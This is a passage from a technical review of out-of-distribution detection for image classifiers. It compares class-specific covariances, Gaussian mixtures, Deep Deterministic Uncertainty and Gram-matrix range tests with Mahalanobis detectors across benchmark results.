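Giving each class its own overall scale hardly helps either. If Σₖ = sₖΣ and the distances are much larger than ν, the terms involving sₖ nearly cancel, leaving only −ν log sₖ. With ν = 5 and 1,024 features, changing a class's covariance from 0.5Σ to 1.5Σ changes Q by about 5.5, as much as changing the squared distance by about 0.5%. A very heavy-tailed class has members at many different distances, so its overall scale is weak evidence of whether an input belongs to it.

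Fitting a Student-t can still change the covariance estimate. When the fit uses EM, each training point has weight (ν + d)/(ν + D), where d is the feature dimension and D is the point's squared Mahalanobis distance from its class mean. With ν = 5, a point at twice the typical squared distance therefore counts about half as much. For small ν, this weighting is close to rescaling every deviation from the class mean to the same Mahalanobis length. It resembles ℓ2 normalization, except that ℓ2 normalization rescales whole feature vectors.

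Heavy-tailed models have a clearer advantage in classification, where the covariances differ in shape as well as size. Zabolotnii used the data to estimate the function of the distance, instead of assuming a Gaussian or Student-t distribution. On six financial series, the resulting classifier outperformed QDA on the three with the heaviest tails (oil, the S&P 500 and the yen–dollar rate) and matched it on the other three. These experiments only tested how well the classifier separates two known classes, so they don't show whether it would recognize unfamiliar inputs.

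### What the extra matrices cost

A covariance matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries, so separate matrices for a thousand ImageNet classes would have about 525 million, several times the number of weights in a base-size ViT.

Estimation error would also be severe. Even with 1,300 training images, the most that any ImageNet class has, the inflation described in the section on small samples would make the squared distances of new ID inputs nearly five times too large. Splitting such a class into two components of 650 images each would make both covariance matrices singular.

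A developer can reduce this burden by using fewer features, restricting the form of the covariance matrices, or training the network so that its features suit the Gaussian model.

### Mixtures on reduced features

Ahuja and colleagues took the first route, averaging neighboring activations in groups of four and then applying principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions of highest variance. Keeping 99.5% of the variance removed up to 90% of the dimensions. They then fitted a shared covariance, a separate covariance per class, and a Gaussian mixture per class to three layers of each network. The table gives the AUROC for the outermost layer they modeled and the next one in.

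| Network and training data | OOD set | Layer | Shared | Separate | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Outermost | 92.1% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Small network, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Next | 75.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Outermost | 90.0% | 93.1% | 94.2% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | Next | 84.3% | 82.9% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Outermost | 77.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
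| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Next | 73.3% | 84.7% | 85.2% |

Using a separate covariance for each class raised the AUROC by 1.5 points in the outermost layer, 6.0 in the next and 9.0 in the one after. Gaussian mixtures raised it by 2.0, 5.5 and 8.1 points. These figures are averages over all tests, including those on images altered to fool the network. Most of the benefit therefore comes from dropping the shared covariance, and additional components add little. The gains are smallest in the outermost layer, close to where most current Mahalanobis detectors operate.

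CIFAR-10 and MNIST are favorable cases because they have about 5,000 and 6,000 images per class, respectively. Reducing the dimensions may also discard the directions that reveal an OOD input, as it did for the manufacturing defects in Rippel and colleagues' experiments.

*Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) applies the same approach to robots controlled by a vision-language model. Its detector reduces the features to 64 dimensions with PCA, fits a Gaussian mixture to represent different clusters of tasks, and measures novelty by the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component. This score leaves out the log-determinant and the mixture weights, so it favors wide components.

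### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, instead change how the network learns its features. Their method, DDU, fits one Gaussian with its own covariance to each class after training and scores an input by its total density,

q(z) = ∑ₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ).

They use this density to detect unfamiliar inputs and the softmax probabilities to detect ambiguous ones. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ambiguous but familiar, so it should have a high density and an uncertain label.

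Their main concern is feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, so no density model can separate them. To discourage collapse, they train the network with spectral normalization, which limits each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector.

The limit works together with residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output f(x). If f stretches the difference between two inputs by at most a factor c, then

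(1 − c) ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖x + f(x) − y − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − y‖.

The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, and the lower bound keeps different inputs apart in feature space. With c = 0.5, one block multiplies distances by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

The lower bound only helps if c is below 1, but in practice c can be much larger. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a later extension of this approach, sets c to 3, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative. *probly* (2026), which describes DDU among other uncertainty methods, says that the two bounds hold only approximately. The case for spectral normalization therefore has to rest on experiments.

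In one experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues found that the choice of network affected whether density separated OOD data from training data. They trained on handwritten digits, including ambiguous ones, and used Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing as OOD data. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped with LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without residual connections, but not with a spectrally normalized ResNet-18.

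The next table gives AUROC for a Wide-ResNet, averaged over 25 runs, except for the last column. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained networks, so it takes several times as much compute as a single network. The ensemble figures are for the better of its two scores.

| Training data | OOD set | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
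| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.4% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.5% | 83.1% | 83.0% |

DDU matches the ensemble with a single network. These results don't show how much the separate covariances contribute, because the comparison doesn't include a shared covariance fitted to features from the same spectrally normalized network.

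The results are much weaker on ImageNet. Against ImageNet-O, a difficult set of images from other classes, DDU had an AUROC of 59.4% with a ResNet-50 and 63.2% with a wider version. Both are better than softmax entropy, which had about 50%, but still poor. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 1,300 images per class are too few to determine the class covariances, however the network is trained.

### Mixtures on pretrained ImageNet networks

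Müller and Hein argue that Gaussian mixtures have worked on small datasets but need changes to training, such as spectral normalization. In their view, nobody has yet made them work as post-hoc detectors at ImageNet scale.

Their own comparison of 44 networks includes a Gaussian mixture called GMN. The appendix says it is fitted to ℓ2-normalized features and scored by log-probability, and cites Mukhoti and colleagues for the method. It doesn't give the number of components or the form of the covariances, but the citation suggests one Gaussian per class, each with its own full covariance.

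The mixture has a mean FPR95 of 56.3%, versus 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. The mixture beats the plain distance on only three networks and Mahalanobis++ on none. Since Mahalanobis++ uses the same normalized features, the 21-point gap between the two must come from the mixture's density model and the way it turns densities into scores.

If each class does have its own full covariance, estimation error should make the gap grow with the number of features. It broadly does.

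| Network | Features | Mixture | Mahalanobis++ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02, tiny | 192 | 54.1% | 48.1% | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 768 | 38.6% | 28.3% | 10.3 |
| SwinV2-B | 1,024 | 57.7% | 26.7% | 31.0 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 1,280 | 77.9% | 40.2% | 37.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 89.5% | 52.0% | 37.5 |

The pattern is loose, since a large ConvNeXtV2 with 1,536 features has a gap of only 14 points. Estimation error also can't explain the whole gap, because the mixture still does worse with 192 features, where a class-specific covariance should keep about 92% of the signal. The threshold problem from the two-scale example may explain some of the rest, since classes with different log-determinants have different typical densities.

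### Pooling again when classes are small

Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* They tested class-specific and pooled covariances on the same networks, with and without normalization, using long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the images and many have very few. The AUROC figures below are for a simple classifier trained on long-tailed versions of the CIFAR datasets.

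| Features | Covariance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Class-specific | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Raw | Pooled | 45.4% | 54.8% |
| Normalized | Class-specific | 77.7% | 72.0% |
| Normalized | Pooled | 85.7% | 78.4% |

On raw features, neither pooled nor class-specific covariances do much better than chance. Rare classes have longer feature vectors than common ones (13–49% longer in the networks that Peng and colleagues plotted), and pooling can't correct that. Once normalization removes the difference, pooling adds 6 to 8 points. Pooling beat class-specific covariances on normalized features in 18 of 22 comparisons across training methods and datasets. The four exceptions all involved networks trained with methods designed for long-tailed OOD detection.

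### Sharing information between classes

Linderman and colleagues propose a compromise between a single pooled covariance and a separate estimate for each class. In their full-covariance model, the estimate for a class is roughly a weighted average of the shared matrix and the class's own matrix. This is a form of shrinkage with the shared covariance as the target instead of the identity. An EM algorithm learns the strength of the shrinkage from the training data, so the method needs no OOD examples.

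The model also allows for uncertainty in each covariance. Averaging the Gaussian density over all plausible covariances gives a Student-t density, whose tails are heavier when a class has fewer examples. The score compares this density with the density expected for a new class. When all classes share one covariance, the score is almost the same as the relative Mahalanobis distance.

Linderman and colleagues also tested two simpler versions. The diagonal model uses the eigenvectors of the shared covariance as coordinates and estimates only a variance per class in each direction. The coupled model adds a scale factor for each class, because a class that varies more than average in one direction tends to do so in most others.

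They used a ResNet-18 with 512 features for CIFAR and a ViT with 768 features for ImageNet. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.4% | 80.2% / 83.0% | 80.0% / 92.6% |
| Full covariance per class | 90.6% / 93.5% | 79.2% / 81.2% | 70.7% / 86.3% |
| Diagonal per class | 89.1% / 90.9% | 79.2% / 82.9% | 80.6% / 90.9% |
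| Coupled diagonal | 88.3% / 90.7% | 78.1% / 79.3% | 81.0% / 90.7% |

Full covariances help only on CIFAR-10, which has about ten images per feature in each class, compared with about one for CIFAR-100 and fewer than two for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the full model loses more than nine points on near-OOD images, even though its covariances are pulled towards the shared matrix. Linderman and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and suspect that applying the same strength of pull in all directions is too crude. When they tested smaller feature sets, increasing the number of features beyond 128 did not improve the full model's detection.

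The coupled model has the best near-OOD result on ImageNet, so it comes closest here to a successful post-hoc model with class-specific covariances at that scale. But it beats the relative Mahalanobis distance by only one point, and trails it by nearly two on far-OOD images. It also classifies in-distribution images less accurately (76.5% compared with 80.4%).

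## Gram-matrix statistics: checking feature correlations without a Gaussian

A separate covariance or mixture for each class needs more data than most classes have. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, used no density model. Their detector computes statistics from Gram matrices, which measure how strongly the channels of a network layer respond at the same places in an image. It records the range of each statistic over the training images of each class, then adds up how far a new image's statistics fall outside those ranges.

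### Gram matrices and covariance matrices

A convolutional layer turns an image into a stack of feature maps, also called channels. Each channel records how strongly the layer responds to one pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, at every position in the image. With n channels and m positions, the output is an n × m matrix F. Its Gram matrix is

G = FFᵀ, with entries Gᵢⱼ = ∑ₓ Fᵢₓ Fⱼₓ,

where x runs over the positions. An entry is large when channels i and j are both strongly active at the same positions.

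The Mahalanobis detector's covariance also comes from products of features, but averaged over the whole training set. A Gram matrix sums these products over positions within a single image, without subtracting a mean, so each image has its own Gram matrix at each layer. The Gram-matrix detector checks this matrix as a description of the image, whereas the Mahalanobis detector uses its covariance to weight deviations.

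Shuffling the positions leaves G unchanged, so the matrix captures which patterns occur together but not where. This makes it a good description of texture. Programs that repaint a photograph in the style of a painting use Gram matrices to describe the painting's texture.

The network usually averages over spatial positions to produce its last feature vector z. The Gram matrix of z would be zzᵀ, which contains no information beyond z, so the detector also uses the feature maps of earlier layers. Sastry and Oore reason that an image is probably OOD if the network labels it as a dog but its intermediate activity is unlike that for other dogs.

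### The algorithm

The detector computes ten versions of each Gram matrix. The version of order p raises every activation to the power p, multiplies as before, and takes the p-th root of each entry:

Gᵢⱼ⁽ᵖ⁾ = (∑ₓ Fᵢₓᵖ Fⱼₓᵖ)^(1/p), for p = 1, …, 10.

Higher orders give more weight to strong activations. Suppose the product of two channels is 0.02 at each of 100 positions. The order-1 entry is 2, the same as if the product were 2 at one position and zero elsewhere. At order 2, the weak responses give 0.2, while the single strong one still gives 2. Sastry and Oore added the higher orders after noticing that OOD images could go undetected because many tiny activations added up to normal-looking values.

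The full procedure is:

1. Pass the training images through the network and group them by predicted class.
2. For each class, layer and order, store the minimum and maximum of every Gram entry.
3. Compute the same entries for a new image and compare them with the ranges of its predicted class. An entry v inside the range [a, b] has a deviation of 0. Below the range the deviation is (a − v)/|a|, and above it (v − b)/|b|.
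4. Add up the deviations over all entries and orders of a layer, which gives δₗ for layer l.
5. Divide each δₗ by its average over held-out ID images and add up the results: Δ = ∑ₗ δₗ / E[δₗ].
6. Reject the image if Δ exceeds the 95th percentile of the ID images' totals.

The division in step 5 keeps layers with many channels from dominating the total. No step uses OOD data.

### A layer with two channels

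For example, a layer with two channels and three positions could have activations F = [[1, 0, 2], [0, 1, 1]], where each row is a channel. In the order-1 Gram matrix, the first diagonal entry is 1² + 0² + 2² = 5 and the off-diagonal entry is 1×0 + 0×1 + 2×1 = 2.

| Order | Channel 1 with itself | Channel 1 with channel 2 | Channel 2 with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 2 | 1.41 |
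| 10 | 4.00 | 2 | 1.07 |

As the order rises, each entry approaches the largest product at any one position. The off-diagonal entry is 2 at every order because the two channels are both nonzero only at the third position.

If the off-diagonal entry ranged from 0.5 to 1.6 in the training images of the predicted class, the new value of 2 would deviate by (2 − 1.6)/1.6 = 0.25. A value of 0.4 would deviate by 0.2, and any value from 0.5 to 1.6 would have a deviation of 0.

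Multiplying all the activations by t multiplies the entries of every order by t². An image with activations at half the usual strength therefore has entries a quarter of the usual size, which may fall below the minimum. The Mahalanobis detector has no such lower limit, which is why it accepts short feature vectors. The lower limit is weaker than the upper one, though, because a non-negative value can fall at most 100% below its minimum but can exceed its maximum by any amount. If the minimum is zero, even the weakest response can't fall below it.

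### What the range test avoids and what it still needs

The range test requires no density and no matrix inverse, so heavy tails don't violate its assumptions and a small sample can't make it singular. It does need enough images to find the range. A fresh ID value is equally likely to take any rank among itself and n training values, and it falls outside their range only if it is the lowest or the highest. For any continuous distribution, the probability is therefore

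2 / (n + 1).

This is 18% for 10 training images, 0.4% for 500 and 0.04% for 5,000.

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries per order, or about 1.3 million over ten orders. With 5,000 training images per class, a new ID image would have about 0.04% of these entries out of range on average, or about 525. Almost every ID image therefore has some deviation, and the detector relies on OOD images having more. This is why the layer averages and the threshold have to come from held-out images.

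A range also depends on just two training images, so one odd image can widen it. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, found such an effect in networks trained with wrong labels. The Gram detector did slightly better with ranges from a small, correctly labeled validation set than with ranges from the large mislabeled training set. The Mahalanobis distance, whose means and covariance average out individual errors, did better with the larger set.

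Finally, the test checks each entry separately and treats all values inside the range alike. An image whose entries all lie just inside their limits scores zero, the same as a typical image, even if no training image combined such values. The detector accounts for correlations between channels, but not for correlations between Gram entries.

### Memory and row sums

For 1,000 classes, the minima and maxima of one 512-channel layer come to about 2.6 billion numbers, or more than 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sastry and Oore therefore replaced the individual entries with row sums, which are 7 and 4 at order 1 in the example. This reduces the total for the same layer to about 10 million numbers, or 41 megabytes. Using row sums changed their results by less than half a percentage point, and they used them for their main experiments.

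### Results against a tuned Mahalanobis detector

Sastry and Oore used the ResNet and DenseNet classifiers released by Lee and colleagues. They compared their method with the full 2018 Mahalanobis detector, tuned on a sample of the OOD images it would be tested on. The figures below are FPR95 values for the ResNet.

| Training data | OOD set | Softmax confidence | Tuned Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
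| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 49.5% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes, resized | 50.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes, cropped | 51.4% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 66.7% | 58.4% | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.7% | 8.1% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes, resized | 81.2% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes, cropped | 81.3% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 87.8% |
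| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 1.6% | 14.2% |

The 12.2% in the top row is probably a copying error. Lee and colleagues reported 3.6% for what appears to be the same network and test, a figure that better fits the other two metrics in Sastry and Oore's table. The Gram detector's 2.4% would still be lower than 3.6%.

Their main comparison had 24 combinations of network, training data and OOD set. The Gram detector was the best method in 15, tied for best in six and second in three. However, 18 of the 24 used photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Zhang and colleagues left the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet sets out of OpenOOD because their images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial, and a detector based on texture should be especially good at detecting such artifacts. The other six combinations pair house numbers with CIFAR images, and the Gram detector did better than the competing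 method in three of them and worse in three. That is still a strong result, because the Gram detector uses no OOD images and the competing method was tuned on them.

### Which parts do the work

Sastry and Oore also replaced the range test with a sum of each statistic's squared deviation from its mean, divided by its variance. This amounts to using a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance, so comparing it with the range test shows directly whether dropping the Gaussian helps. The table gives the mean FPR95 over all pairs except CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100.

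| Gram entries used | Range test | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| Off-diagonal only | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| All | 4.3% | 10.1% |

The range test is clearly better on average. Sastry and Oore point out that the statistics are not normally distributed, so the Gaussian version gives low probabilities to ID images too. But the Gaussian version did better for a ResNet trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 images, with an FPR95 of 5.1% compared with 14.5% for the range test.

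The correlations between channels matter very little. The diagonal entries, which measure only how strongly each channel responds on its own, do almost as well as the full matrix. Most of the detector's success therefore seems to come from checking individual channels at many depths.

The detector doesn't need multiple positions either. In a fully connected layer each unit has one value, so with non-negative activations the p-th root undoes the power and all ten orders give the same result. On three such networks trained on handwritten digits, the detector accepted 4–6% of Fashion-MNIST clothing images, while softmax confidence accepted 26–55%.

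When Sastry and Oore tested convolutional networks using one order at a time, higher orders improved detection in 24 of 28 comparisons before the gains leveled off. They stopped at order 10 because larger powers need extra computation to avoid numerical overflow. The exceptions include CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 on both networks, where higher orders made detection worse. Sastry and Oore could not explain why.

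Dividing by the layer averages matters as well. Without that step, the range test's mean FPR95 rises from 4.3% to 9.6%.

### The weakness on near-OOD images

With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the Gram detector did worse than softmax confidence on both networks. On the ResNet, its AUROC was 79.0%, compared with 86.4% for softmax confidence and 88.2% for the tuned Mahalanobis detector. On the DenseNet, its AUROC was 72.0%, compared with 89.3% for softmax confidence and 58.5% for the Mahalanobis detector. *Why Should we Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2019) also points out this weakness.

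The early layers are the likely reason. They respond to edges, colors and fine textures, and Sastry and Oore found that they separated their OOD sets best. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of photographs and have much the same edges and textures, so the early layers add mostly noise. Skipping the division by layer averages gives more weight to layers with many channels, usually the deeper ones, and it raised the ResNet's AUROC from 79.0% to 84.2%.

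A related detector allows a cleaner test of this explanation. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) also compare statistics with training ranges, but use no products of channels. They record each channel's minimum, maximum and share of positions where it is active, along with the last feature vector. They normalize everything except the shares, split each class into clusters with their own ranges, and count the values that fall outside those ranges. The table shows the AUROC on a ResNet-18 as they added earlier layers.

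| Layers used | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Last feature vector only | 90.0% / 92.5% | 79.6% / 83.5% |
| With two convolutional layers | 90.7% / 94.5% | 77.5% / 88.0% |
| With four convolutional layers | 90.7% / 95.5% | 76.2% / 89.9% |

Earlier layers improve far-OOD detection on both datasets. They barely change near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 and harm it on CIFAR-100. The range test itself can evidently detect near-OOD images, since it reaches 90% on CIFAR-10 using only the last feature vector.

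Clustering makes the ranges tighter but leaves fewer images for each. Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of clusters to the square root of the class size, which gives about 70 images per cluster on CIFAR-10 and 22 on CIFAR-100. By the formula above, a fresh ID value would fall outside the range about 3% and 9% of the time, respectively. Using more clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly worsened near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, and they attribute the decline to noisy extremes in small clusters.

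Another remedy is to combine the Gram score with the classifier's confidence. Sastry and Oore tried this on networks trained with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a separate set of unrelated images. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, FPR95 was 61.1% for the Gram score, 26.1% for softmax confidence and 27.1% for the two together. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and resized LSUN scenes as the OOD set, the figures were 1.6%, 41.7% and 2.6%. The combination was close to the better of the two scores in both cases. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) pairs the Gram detector with a similar training method.

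### Scores on OpenOOD

The Gram detector looks much weaker on OpenOOD. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ResNets and obtained the following AUROC values for near-OOD and far-OOD sets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

| Training data | Gram, near / far | Mahalanobis, near / far | Softmax confidence, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.7% / 71.7% | 84.2% / 89.7% | 88.0% / 90.7% |
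| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% / 73.4% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 80.3% / 77.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 67.7% / 71.2% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 83.3% / 90.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 61.7% / 79.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% | 76.0% / 85.2% |

The Gram detector beats the Mahalanobis distance in four of the eight comparisons but never beats softmax confidence, the simplest baseline.

On CIFAR-100, the choice of test sets explains much of the drop. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) reports the Gram detector's AUROC separately for each far-OOD dataset: 95.6% on SVHN, 80.7% on MNIST, 70.8% on Textures and 46.4% on Places365. The SVHN figure is close to the 96.0% that Sastry and Oore reported with a different ResNet. On Places365, the detector does worse than chance, so it tends to score the scenes as less anomalous than new CIFAR-100 images.

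The CIFAR-10 scores are harder to explain, though software differences may contribute. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues later modified OpenOOD's Gram code, and the best of their several CIFAR-10 networks had a median AUROC of 94.5% over seven OOD sets, but most of those sets were easy.

Their study compared 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, most of them trained with some wrong labels. When only the best classifier for each training set was counted, the Gram detector ranked first overall. With correct CIFAR-10 labels, it scored 94.5% against 96.1% for the Mahalanobis distance, but when human error made 40% of the labels wrong, it scored 88.6% against 86.7%. Counting only the best classifiers hides how much the Gram detector depends on architecture. It worked well on ResNet-18 but often did worse than chance on the other two, MLP-Mixer and a compact transformer.

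### Medicine, astronomy and food sorting

Researchers in medicine and astronomy have adapted the method. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) applies it to health data with class-specific ranges and a 95th-percentile threshold, much as in the original. For images of skin lesions, *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2023) rescales every Gram entry to between 0 and 1 so that all the minima and maxima are on the same scale. *A semi-supervised Machine Learning search for never-seen Gravitational-Wave sources* (2020) uses only order-1 matrices from some layers, which saves computation and storage but omits the high orders that helped most in the original experiments.

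The Gram detector's strongest results come from industrial sorting. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed over 3.1 million objects, mostly food, as they fell through a sorting machine. They trained networks on four tasks, such as telling apart 12 varieties of wheat, and compared 22 post-hoc detectors. The Gram detector, run with the modified code, had the lowest error in every category. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the four tasks and two architectures.

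| OOD images | Gram | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Other foods (near-OOD) | 35.7% | 48.2% |
| Non-food objects (far-OOD) | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| Unrelated photographs | 0.0% | 20.4% |
| Synthetic images | 0.4% | 23.7% |

The synthetic images include blank pictures and noise, which Mahalanobis detectors often accept. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the good results of feature-based detectors on this dataset to its controlled conditions. Each image shows one object against the same blue background, so the features of a class vary little and the ranges in a range test are narrow.

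Near-OOD detection is still far from reliable. With the threshold set to accept 99% of ID images, as a food producer might require to avoid waste, the Gram detector accepted 54.6% of the other foods. On the almond-sorting task with a ResNet-18, even at the usual 95% threshold, it accepted 93.4% of rye flakes, 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts as almonds. It also loses its lead on some pretrained networks. With a pretrained ConvNeXt on the same task, its FPR95 on other foods was 36.6%, compared with 23.4% for ViM.

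## Does a closer Gaussian fit explain better detection?

The Gram-matrix detector outperforms the Mahalanobis distance at sorting food without fitting a Gaussian at all, so good detection doesn't require a Gaussian model. A closer fit could still be what makes the Mahalanobis detector itself work better. Müller and Hein start from the hypothesis that violations of the two Gaussian assumptions cause its uneven performance, though they conclude only that the failures "are related to" those violations. Their case runs as follows:

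1. The Mahalanobis score follows from a model in which every class is Gaussian and all classes share one covariance.
2. The features of some networks violate this model.
3. The detector performs worse on those networks.
4. Normalization brings the features closer to the model and also improves detection.
5. So misfit causes the failures.

The premises don't strictly imply the conclusion, because something else could also explain them. The derivation of the score is correct, and the measured norms, tails and class variances clearly depart from the model in most networks. The doubtful steps are the third and fourth.

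### Do poorly fitting networks detect worse?

The best evidence that a closer Gaussian fit explains better detection is the comparison of augreg with augreg2, two ViTs that share a pretrained checkpoint. The one with well-behaved features accepts less than half as many NINCO images. The comparison across more networks supports this explanation much less. Müller and Hein computed the variance-deviation score, which measures how unequal the class covariances are, for eleven networks. The table shows the six networks that earlier tables left out, with the change that normalization makes.

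| Network | Pretrained on a larger dataset? | Variance-deviation score | FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, miil recipe | Yes | 0.12 → 0.09 | 56.2% → 35.4% |
| ViT-B/16, caption-trained | Yes | 0.17 → 0.08 | 57.2% → 35.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 0.17 → 0.11 | 48.7% → 28.8% |
| EVA02-B | Yes | 0.21 → 0.14 | 31.7% → 23.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 0.22 → 0.12 | 64.6% → 50.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | No | 0.22 → 0.14 | 58.9% → 44.7% |

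Before normalization, the deviation score has practically no relationship with FPR95 on NINCO across the eleven networks (rank correlation about 0.07). The miil network has the second-lowest score, yet its detector accepts over half of the NINCO images, while EVA02-B has a much higher score and accepts under a third. The two versions of ConvNeXtV2-B have nearly the same score, 0.23 with ImageNet-21K pretraining and 0.22 without, but their FPR95 values are 30.3% and 58.9%, respectively. The score covers only Assumption II, so heavy tails might correlate better with detection performance, but Müller and Hein drew quantile-quantile plots for too few networks to tell.

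Comparing each network before and after normalization removes most of the differences in architecture and training. If poor fit were the main cause of poor detection, the networks whose fit improves most should also gain most in detection. The rank correlation between the two improvements is about 0.45 across all eleven networks, but about zero without SwinV2-B, which improves most on both measures, and the augreg ViT, which improves on neither. For example, normalization lowers the miil network's deviation score by only 0.03 but its FPR95 by 21 points, while for ConvNeXt-B without pretraining the drops are 0.10 and 14 points.

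### A correct ranking without a correct density

FPR95 and AUROC depend only on how a detector ranks inputs, so a detector can use a density that is wrong everywhere and still perform as well as one that uses the true density. The Student-t distribution with a shared covariance was an example.

A poor Gaussian fit affects detection only if it changes how the detector ranks inputs. Unequal class spreads can do this, because the same distance can be extreme in one class and ordinary in another. Uneven feature norms also distort the covariance estimate. Each training vector contributes to Σ in proportion to the square of its deviation, so a deviation three times as long counts nine times as much, and the longest vectors largely determine which directions have high estimated variance.

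This reply preserves the argument in a narrower form. A given distance must mean the same thing for every class and in every direction, which doesn't require the classes to be Gaussian. Giving each class its own covariance would be the obvious test, but on ImageNet the error in estimating so many matrices is large enough to hide any benefit.

### A perfect fit that detects nothing

A good Gaussian fit to the ID features also doesn't determine where the OOD features fall. Suppose that a single feature lies between −3 and −2 for half of the ID inputs and between 2 and 3 for the other half. No Gaussian fits these values well. Replace each value with the standard normal value of the same rank, so that the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. The ID values are now exactly Gaussian. But an OOD input anywhere in the gap has half of the ID values below it, so it maps to 0, the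 center of the distribution, and gets the best possible score. The detector also accepted inputs in the gap before the transformation, so the perfect fit did not help detect them.

Ranking by the true density admits the fewest OOD inputs if they are spread evenly through feature space. But whether they are spread evenly depends on the coordinates, which a nonlinear step such as normalization changes. Real OOD images are also not spread evenly.

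To find where OOD images differ from ID images, Janiak and colleagues measured how much more each eigenvector of the covariance adds, on average, to the Mahalanobis distance of OOD images than to that of ID images. One version of BEiTv2 had a larger gap than another in many directions, but its FPR95 was no better, because the ID and OOD distributions can overlap heavily even when their averages are far apart. They also recomputed the FPR95 using only the directions with the most variance, or only those with the least. Some networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K got its best result mainly from low-variance directions. Two networks' features could therefore fit a Gaussian equally well but differ in which directions separate OOD from ID images.

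The most useful layer also varies. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, combined Mahalanobis scores from four blocks of a ResNet and chose the weights using one OOD set at a time. The best weights changed with the set, even between SSB-hard and NINCO. Measurements of the ID features could not have predicted this change. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, likewise warn that a check on ID data can test their method's assumptions but can't show which OOD inputs will arrive.

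### Can points on a sphere be Gaussian?

Normalization can improve the Gaussian fit even though normalized vectors lie on a sphere and so can't be exactly Gaussian. In high dimensions, lying on a sphere conflicts only slightly with being Gaussian.

Giving every feature vector the same length causes only a slight departure from a Gaussian, judging by the fourth moment, which is sensitive to the tails. If points are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and each coordinate has variance 1, the average fourth power of a coordinate is 3d/(d + 2). This is 2.994 for 1,024 features and 2.88 for 50, compared with exactly 3 for a Gaussian. The heavy tails that Müller and Hein found before normalization are a far larger departure. Real classes cover a small patch of the sphere unevenly, so their tails still have to be measured.

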